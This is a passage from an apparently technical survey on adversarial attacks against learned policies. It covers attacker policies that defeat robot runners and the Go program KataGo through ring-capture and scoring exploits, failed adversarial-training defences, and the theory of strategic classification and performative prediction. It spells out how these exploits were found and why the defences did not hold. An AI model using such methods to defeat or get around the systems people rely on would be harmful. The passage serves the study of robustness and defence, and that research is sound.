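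In the machine example, a repair costs 2 if it comes in time and 5 after a breakdown, and the best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse policy has a lower threshold, so when the machine is badly worn, its true condition is well past the threshold and a slightly false reading does not change the decision to repair. If the threshold is too low, the policy makes unnecessary repairs.

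These guarantees apply only to the policy with noise added, which may perform worse than the original. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters only the first reading of a run, reasoning that the effects carry through to later steps. Their budget covers the whole run, while the budgets in the attack studies apply to each step separately. If an attacker shifts each of 1,000 readings by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean distance over the whole run is about $32\,\varepsilon$. Covering that shift would take roughly 32 times as much noise, which in most tasks would also hide the state from the policy.

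## How can a weak opponent beat a strong learned policy?

An attacker who cannot tamper with a policy's sensors can still influence what the policy observes by acting in the same environment. Gleave and colleagues trained attackers of this kind and called them adversarial policies. An adversarial policy learns to use ordinary actions to make one particular policy, the victim, fail. It need not be good at the game in general. One such attacker won almost every game against the strongest Go program then publicly available, but lost to amateurs.

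### The victim as part of the environment

In a two-player game, the best action for one player depends on what the other will do. If both are learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A victim with a fixed policy removes this difficulty, because the attacker can treat the victim's reactions as part of the environment. If $T$ gives the probability of the next state in the game and $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy, the attacker faces

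$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $a$ is the attacker's action and $b$ the victim's. As with learned attacks on observations, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the attacker can train on it without the victim's weights. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

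Rock-paper-scissors shows why the attacker can be weak. Suppose the victim plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An attacker that always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 per round. No strategy does better against this victim. But any other player who noticed that the attacker always plays paper could beat it every time by playing scissors.

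That gain of 0.1 is the victim's exploitability, which is how much the best possible response to a policy earns above the value of the game. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. In Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, nobody can compute the best response. Training an attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response does at least as well as any attacker.

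### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. In the blocking game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The attacker controlled the blocker, started from random weights and received a reward only at the end of each bout. Its training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

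The resulting blocker never stands up. It crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The blocker wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the blocker's position caused the falls by replacing the runner's reading of that position with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else about either robot.

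| Blocker | Wins when the runner observes its position | Wins when the runner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it cannot see a normal blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it cannot see the adversarial one. It is therefore physically able to win, and it falls because of how its network responds to the blocker's position. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help.

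Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these falls, since random and limp blockers almost never won. Random and limp goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of penalty shoot-outs, but a goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker misses, so these wins don't show that the kicker was confused. Gleave and colleagues also measured how unusual the activity inside the victim's network was, compared with its activity against a normal opponent. Adversarial opponents produced the most unusual activity, but random opponents were only slightly behind.

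The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls and so cannot win lying down. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. Its win rate was much lower still when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the number of values the attacker controls matters, since it takes 24 numbers to describe the position of a humanoid's joints and 15 for a four-legged robot's. The comparison supports this only weakly, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

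The obvious defence is to train the runner further against the blocker that beats it. This cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this loss, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. The new attackers won by lying where the runner would trip over them, rather than by making it fall from a distance. Tripping an opponent is a more ordinary way to win, so the defence may have made the runner less easily confused.

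### Self-play and tree search in Go

The simulated robots were clumsy, and a stronger policy might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player at the settings used. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

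KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to build a tree of possible continuations. It follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree, evaluates that new position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo also uses this search when it plays against itself to generate training games. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the outcome of the search and its estimates of winning match the results of the games.

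Wang and colleagues changed this procedure in two ways to train an attacker. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required the ability to run the network on any position but not access to its weights. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

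The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory, which under the computer rules stopped that territory from counting. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

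### The encircled group

They repeated the attack against this protected version. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, too late to save the group.

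The attack also works without the extra passing rule. The table shows results against ordinary KataGo, with the attacker limited to 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, because it was tested in only 50 games. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer, which is too slow for a practical defence. The attacker gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests that its strategy does not depend on reading far ahead.

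This attack needed far more computing than the first. It took 2,223 days on a single V100, a graphics processor used for training neural networks. Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the share to 10%. Either share is large for an attack, but others can use the weakness without having to find it again. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, studied the recorded games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

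Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. Human players adapted better, using the same idea to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

Amateurs beat the attacker, because anyone who understands the threat can capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Professionals had used KataGo for training and analysis for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so ordinary use, even by experts, had not been a good test for it.

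### Training on hand-made positions

Go should be an easy game to defend because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already superhuman, and people can explain the attack to a novice in a few minutes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it.

KataGo's developers had started the first of these in December 2022. They began 0.08% of self-play games from positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network with only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

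Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. Both still lost to variants of the ring. The attack on the second used a longer and larger ring than the original and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. This network had already trained on positions from Tseng and colleagues' earlier, closely related attacks, because the developers had added them to the training data three months before.

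The December network also had a weakness that did not involve a ring. The attacker could arrange the board so that KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network's input includes the moves that this rule forbids.

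### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, which preserved most of KataGo's ordinary strength.

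Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time. It also beat all the earlier attackers, as long as it used at least 16 visits. But the final version, playing at 4,096 visits, lost 59% of its games to an attacker trained against it afterwards. A separate attacker, which had never met the intermediate versions, also found a ring attack. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of recorded games, this attacker first leads KataGo to make bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap of two points between them. These are usually efficient and strong, but here they become part of a ring.

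This defence also made KataGo a little weaker. The original network, trained without it, beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs mostly use convolutional networks, which process the board through small overlapping windows. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might determine whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can directly relate distant points on the board, so it might not have this problem.

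Tseng and colleagues trained a vision-transformer Go program entirely through self-play. At 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. It too misjudged rings, even on a smaller 11-by-11 board. The original KataGo attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games. After further training, the attacker won 78%, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

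The table shows the win rates of attackers trained against each defence. The second column compares the attacker's total training compute with that of its victim.

| Defence and attack | Attacker's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023: two-stone gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023: ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
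| Hand-made positions, May 2024: larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds: final attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds: separate attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer: adapted ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The compute in the last row looks high only because the transformer had so little training. Training the attacker had already taken four times as much compute as training the transformer before it was first used against the transformer, and adapting it took less compute than training the transformer.

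The defences gave some protection. The original attacker needed 2,223 processor-days to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker in the third row used 3,671 and won 75%, and the final attacker of the nine rounds used 7,337 and won 59%. Deeper search also became more useful. The separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the original KataGo had lost nearly every game to its own attacker. But the nine rounds gave poor protection when the program searched little. The separate attacker was winning 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 processor-days, sooner than the first attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

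Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that does not depend on how much computing is used. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary player could take over and consistently get a much better result. All three defences fail this test by a wide margin, because amateurs can almost always deal with each of these attacks.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks are much stronger at the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. The announcement reports no tests against ring attacks. Fewer misreadings in ordinary fights would be weak evidence of resistance to them, since the networks that lost to these attacks were already excellent at ordinary fights.

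The earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that transformers solve the problem, but Tseng and colleagues' network was small and briefly trained, and they leave open whether a much deeper one would do better. They also cite a study in which a network combining convolutions with a transformer handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but still made mistakes. Training a new attacker against KataGo's current network would settle the matter. Replaying old attacks would show little, because KataGo's training already includes positions from them.

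### Why strong policies have such weaknesses

A game is transitive if one can rank the players so that each beats everyone ranked below. Neither game here is transitive. In the blocking game, the normal runner beats the normal blocker 53% of the time, the normal blocker beats the runner that cannot observe it 78% of the time, and that runner beats the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker, however, beats the normal runner 86% of the time. In Go, KataGo beats any amateur, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The cycle in Go was unexpected because an earlier theory held that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

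Cycles like these matter for self-play because a program that keeps beating its earlier versions is improving against players similar to itself, and not necessarily against everyone. In a transitive game, it would be improving against everyone. But the lack of transitivity describes the failure more than it explains it, because it doesn't account for why KataGo fails at rings and not at something else.

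Narrow training data from self-play may be part of the answer. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent has the same strength and habits may explore too little. Neither side tries to build a ring and capture it, so neither learns to defend one. This fits the fact that training on ring positions stopped the original attacker. It does not explain why new rings kept working after nine rounds in which almost a fifth of the games were against an attacker that used them. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside, and each of these differences, though trivial to people, was enough to make the network fail again.

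The network therefore also seems to have learned a method for judging groups that generalises badly. A network might, for example, estimate a group's safety by adding up the empty points next to it, piece by piece along the chain of stones. This could work well on a line of stones, but on a ring the sum might go round and count the same points twice. Nobody has shown that KataGo does exactly this, but Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break a ring strongly changed the activity in a few parts of one late layer of the network, with little change in the layer before. Training KataGo against the attack changed the network's activity in the same places.

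A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, proposed a different explanation: the attacks may only delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee, so the search never looks at the right moves. KataGo's developer replied that the later attack on the nine-round defence and the attack on the transformer still target rings. That favours a specific misjudgement of rings over a general failure to look far ahead, though the two-stone gift shows that rings are not the only weakness.

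Narrow data and poor generalisation probably work together. Self-play determines which positions the network trains on, and how the network generalises determines how it plays in the others. The experiments don't show how much each contributes, because all the programs whose design is public learned by self-play. A superhuman Go program trained against a varied population of opponents would be a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues point to methods of this kind that have worked in the video game StarCraft II, and to other alternatives to plain self-play in poker and the board game Stratego. They warn that training with populations takes more computation.

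### A defence with a proof

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, proved that one form of adversarial training does converge to the least exploitable policy. Their setting is more general than the ones above, because the attacker may control the opponent only part of the time. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy otherwise. A smaller $\epsilon$ limits the harm and also makes the attack harder to notice, since the opponent's behaviour looks more normal. The victim's exploitability is

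$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_\nu,\; (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\pi_\alpha\big),$$

where $V$ is the victim's expected return, $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is the opponent's normal policy and $\pi_\alpha$ is the attacker's. This differs from the earlier definition only by a constant when the attacker has full control.

The method relies on the attacker learning much faster than the victim. In the car example, a constant steering bias $v$ and a steady wind of $+1$ or $-1$ never settled when each side fully adapted to the other in turn. Suppose instead that the wind fully adapts after every small change in $v$. It then always blows in the direction of the bias, and the cost per step is $1 + 2.618\,(1+|v|)^2$. The policy can lower this cost only by reducing $|v|$, so the bias shrinks until it is about one small step from zero.

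Even at $v = 0$, the car loses 3.618 per step to the wind. Liu and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. It guarantees a policy that minimizes the harm the best attacker can do, but that harm may still be large.

In the theorem, the average exploitability over training comes within any chosen $\delta$ of the lowest possible value. If the attacker finds its best response before every update, the number of updates grows as $1/\delta^2$ multiplied by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, among other quantities. Go has $10^{172}$ states, so even polynomial growth is impractical. The proof covers only policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. The starting positions must also cover the states that matter later reasonably well, or the bound becomes useless.

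In a version that needs less computation, both sides learn at once, with step sizes proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the victim. For $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker's steps are about 10,000 times as large as the victim's.

The failed defence in Go does not contradict this result, because it met almost none of the theorem's conditions. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against each attacker until it stopped improving, whereas the theorem requires one small step at a time. They ran only nine rounds, while the theorem would require an enormous number, and three of their attackers seem to have got stuck before finding a good response. Attack was already the bottleneck, using 18 times as much computing as defence. Following the theorem more closely would make this imbalance far worse, so their proposal to look for attack algorithms that need less computing seems sensible.

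Liu and colleagues tested their method in a poker game with three cards, where a program could compute the attacker's best response exactly, and in simulated sumo wrestling, where it could not. In poker, training with the exact best response gave the least exploitable policies, and training with a large enough difference in learning speed did almost as well. In wrestling, a newly trained attacker did worse against policies trained with their method than against those trained by self-play or with equal learning speeds. The proof does not cover the neural networks used in wrestling, so the evidence for that result is only experimental.

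### Taking actions away

Self-play also leaves a policy unprepared for changes to its own options. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal actions. This attacker controls the environment instead of an opponent, like a platform operator that could disable some of a program's functions. The attacker usually removes one action per situation and always leaves at least one available.

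Kujur tested the attack on a small family of poker games. In the largest, with 5,531 situations in which the victim may have to act, the victim lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions available and 0.63 when actions were removed at random. When a trained attacker chose which actions to remove, the victim lost 3.00 per hand, 4.8 times the loss from random removal. In the smallest game, the ratio was 2.2. In a separate test of that game, random removal affected exactly as many situations as the attacker did, and the attacker still did more than twice the damage.

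The attacker does best by removing an action in common situations where it is much better than the remaining ones. Removing an action worth 2 more than the alternative in a fifth of all hands lowers the player's average payoff by about 0.4 per hand, while removing one worth 10 more in a hundredth of all hands lowers it by about 0.1. In a chase on a small grid, permanently removing the move "up" made no difference because the fleeing player took another route. A trained attacker that chose which move to remove at each position lowered the player's average score from $+0.70$ to $-0.58$.

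Training with randomly missing actions reduced the loss in the smallest poker game of the family from 2.45 to 1.82 per hand, but training with a set of fixed random restrictions did not help. These results come from small games in a single-author study. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect player does worse with fewer options. Kujur does not report how a perfect player would do in the restricted games, so it is unclear how much of the loss better training could prevent.

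## What changes when people adapt to the controller?

Strategic agents want a benefit such as a shorter journey, cheap charging or a loan, whereas the attackers in the last two sections wanted the controller to fail. Strategic agents stop when the effort outweighs the gain, so a designer who knows what they want can predict much of what they will do.

Worst-case design ignores this knowledge. A charging site that prepares for every driver in the city to arrive at once will pay for power that nobody uses. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues argue in *Strategic Classification* (2015) that zero-sum models are a bad fit for cases such as college admissions, because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) makes a similar point about low-regret algorithms, whose guarantees assume almost nothing about the opponent even though most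 opponents are trying to raise their own payoff rather than lower someone else's.

### Moving first

The usual model is a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a rule $x$, and a follower observes it and picks the response $y$ that is best for the follower. If $u$ is the leader's payoff and $v$ the follower's, the leader solves

$$\max_x \; u\big(x, \text{br}(x)\big), \qquad \text{br}(x) = \arg\max_y v(x,y).$$

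Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that a leader who commits first can secure a higher payoff than at the equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time.

Suppose a patrol robot can guard one of two loading bays each night. A thief gains 3 from bay A or 1 from bay B if the bay is unguarded, and nothing otherwise. If the robot always guards A, the thief goes to B and gains 1. If the robot instead chooses at random each night, guarding A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, the thief expects 0.75 from either bay, and no other split leaves the thief with less.

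The owner should use this split even if a theft from B would hurt ten times as much as one from A. At this split the thief has no preference, so guarding B even slightly more often sends the thief to A. Haghtalab and colleagues proved more generally that if the defender wastes no resources on targets the attacker would leave alone, the defender's best allocation is also the one that leaves the attacker with the least. To find it, the defender has to know how the attacker values the targets.

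### Strategic classification

Much of the theory began with classifiers, which are simpler than controllers because they make one decision about each person. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) each applicant. The other player, Contestant, can change an applicant's features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Jury wants the decision to match the correct label for the original features. Contestant wants the applicant to be accepted, which is worth 2 more than rejection, so it changes the features only if that costs less than 2.

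Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school but which parents can increase by buying more. Suppose each book costs 0.05 in units of Contestant's payoff and the school wants the children whose homes originally had more than 100 books. Parents will then buy up to 39 books to get their child in. If the school announces a cut-off of 140, families who started with 101 or more will reach it and the others won't try, so every decision is correct. But a family that started with 110 books has to buy 30 more to get a place its child already deserved.

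This solution relies on several assumptions. Jury knows the cost function, Contestant knows the classifier and responds in the best possible way, and buying books does not make a child a better student. The cost must also have a convenient form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

Under a separable cost, everyone whose $c_1(x)$ is high enough can reach the cheapest accepted set of features. Any classifier therefore acts as a cut-off on $c_1$, and Jury only has to learn where to put it. This is easy even when the correct labels follow a pattern that is very hard to learn. But even the best cut-off may classify poorly, as it would if books were free and the school could only accept everyone or no one.

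Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. No polynomial-time algorithm can find one in general unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

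Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard to change. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the assumptions about how hard features were to change were considerably wrong. The messages were real, but the researchers modelled the spammers' changes instead of observing them.

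### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Engineers often deal with changing data by retraining on the latest examples. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when the deployed rule itself causes the change. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a rule with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the rule's loss on an example $z$. Retraining chooses

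$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people have responded to it:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

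In the second formula, the data change along with the rule under consideration. This is the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game.

Consider a car-charging site that reserves $\theta$ units of power for each hour. Drivers learn which sites have power to spare, so demand $z$ averages $10 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra demand that each reserved unit attracts. The loss is $(z-\theta)^2/2 + \theta^2/4$, which penalises a mismatch with demand and also the size of the reserve. For a fixed average demand $m$, the best reserve is $m/1.5$, so retraining follows

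$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{10 + \varepsilon\theta_t}{1.5}.$$

The table shows retraining from zero with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The losses leave out the variance of demand, which would add the same amount to each.

| Reserve | Expected loss if demand stayed the same | Average demand that follows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 6.67 | 16.7 | 13.33 | 33.3 |
| 8.89 | 29.6 | 14.44 | 35.2 |
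| 9.63 | 34.8 | 14.81 | 36.6 |
| 10 (stable) | 37.5 | 15 | 37.5 |

The best reserve is 6.67, which the first retraining happens to reach. Demand has then risen to 13.33, and if it stayed there, a reserve of 8.89 would cut the loss from 33.3 to 29.6. But once the site reserves 8.89, more drivers come and the loss rises to 35.2. Each later retraining likewise lowers the loss on the existing data but raises the actual loss once drivers respond.

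*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice engineers stop retraining when the updates become small enough. At the charging site, they would stop with the reserve close to 10, where the loss is 12.5% above the minimum.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\kappa}{\beta}.$$

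Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that a change of size $\Delta$ in the rule shifts the distribution by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. The size of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must curve upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\kappa$ everywhere, and its slope in $\theta$ may change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as either the rule or the data changes.

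The proof compares two rules that differ by $\Delta$. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. If the loss has curvature of at least $\kappa$, retraining on the two sets of data gives rules that differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\kappa$. Each retraining therefore shrinks the difference if $\beta\varepsilon/\kappa$ is below 1.

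At the charging site, $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are both 1.5, so the theorem guarantees convergence for $\varepsilon$ below 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable reserve by $\varepsilon/1.5$, so retraining actually converges for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.5. The theorem is stricter because it uses one number, $\beta$, for changes in both the rule and the data. At $\varepsilon = 1.6$, retraining produces reserves of 6.67, 13.78, 21.36 and so on, growing without limit. Each reserved unit then attracts more than one unit of demand, so the site does best by reserving nothing.

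Under similar conditions, every stable rule is within $2L\varepsilon/\kappa$ of every optimal one, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining is therefore reasonable when people respond weakly.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model on records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. When the lender instead took a single gradient step each round, the model converged if applicants responded weakly, even though those responses were still stronger than the relevant theorem's limit for convergence. The theoretical limits may therefore be too strict in practice, but the simulated applicants followed a formula, and real ones might respond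 less smoothly.

Neural networks don't meet the conditions on curvature, because their losses are not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, remove the need for this convexity by assuming instead that the data change smoothly with the model's predictions. This assumption is also more realistic, because people respond to decisions and not to a network's weights.

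### When no single rule is stable

People often respond abruptly to a prediction. An example from Perdomo and colleagues could describe a forecast of the share of drivers who will take a certain road. If the forecast is one half or more, everyone avoids the road and the true share is 0. If it is lower, everyone takes the road and the share is 1. No forecast is stable, because none matches the share it produces, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

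*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem with a random mixture of rules. The method runs an online learning algorithm for $T$ rounds and then chooses at random among the $T$ rules it produced. If the algorithm has low regret, no single rule would do much better than the mixture on the data the mixture produces. The possible improvement is at most the regret divided by $T$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary convex losses. The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond.

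In the traffic example, an algorithm that takes small steps raises its forecast slightly when the road is full and lowers it slightly when the road is empty. Its forecasts end up close to one half. No fixed forecast does better than one half over a mixture of full and empty days, so the mixture is almost stable.

This is a strong mathematical result, but a stable outcome can still be bad. Here, every forecast in the mixture is wrong by about one half, and the road is either full or empty. The guarantee also has the same limit as policy regret, because it compares the mixture with other rules only on the responses that the mixture provoked.

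### Policies that change rewards and transitions

A controller can change both the rewards of its actions and how its surroundings react to them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of driverless cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In the paper's model, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces a Markov decision process with its own rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the process it produces.

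Their simplest example has one state and two actions, which could be two roads that a navigation service recommends. If the service sends a share $\theta$ of its cars along road a, the rewards are

$$r(a) = \tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta, \qquad r(b) = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta.$$

Road b is better whenever some cars take road a, so retraining moves everyone to b, where the average reward is $\tfrac12$. Sending a quarter of the cars along a would raise the average to $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because b would be less crowded for the others. But that policy is not stable, because each car on a would do better on b.

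Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a large enough penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for concentrating on a few states and actions. With $S$ states, discount factor $\gamma$ and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ for rewards and transitions, the condition is

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

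With 10 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ has to exceed about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the reward would have almost no effect on a policy trained with this penalty. The theorem shows that retraining can converge, but it is of little use for choosing $\lambda$.

In the experiments, one agent steers a shared vehicle to a goal on a grid, and several followers can overrule it at a penalty. The followers have slightly different maps, so they sometimes disagree with the agent about the best route. The agent retrained up to 1,000 times while the followers kept adjusting to it. Retraining failed to converge when the followers reacted very sharply to small differences in value. When they reacted more smoothly, it converged if $\lambda$ was large enough. Gradient updates also converged with small steps but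 not with large ones.

Several later papers change this model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that adjust gradually to a new policy. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) studies linear systems whose dynamics depend on the controller, and derives a condition for a stable controller to exist. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one.

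Random mixtures are less effective here than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. In both, a mixture is stable if no other policy would do better in the processes that the mixture produces. Global stability weights each state by how often the other policy would visit it, while local stability weights it by how often the deployed policies do. A mixture can therefore be locally stable because it rarely reaches the states where a different policy would do much better.

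Mandal proved that an online algorithm always reaches local stability, even if people respond abruptly, but global stability is sometimes impossible. In his counterexample, a chain of states leads to either a rewarding state or a worthless one, and every mixture of policies could be improved considerably.

If the transition probabilities can change by at most $\varepsilon_P$, his method gets within order $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ of global stability. No method that learns only from its own trajectories can guarantee better than order $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, these bounds are 9 and 0.09, ignoring constants, and the largest possible return is 10. A bound of 9 guarantees almost nothing, so it is still unclear how close to global stability a practical method could get.

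### Misleading a controller while it learns

The people discussed so far respond to the current rule without considering how their actions affect the next one. Someone who deals with the same controller repeatedly may accept a loss now so that it learns a rule that favors them later.

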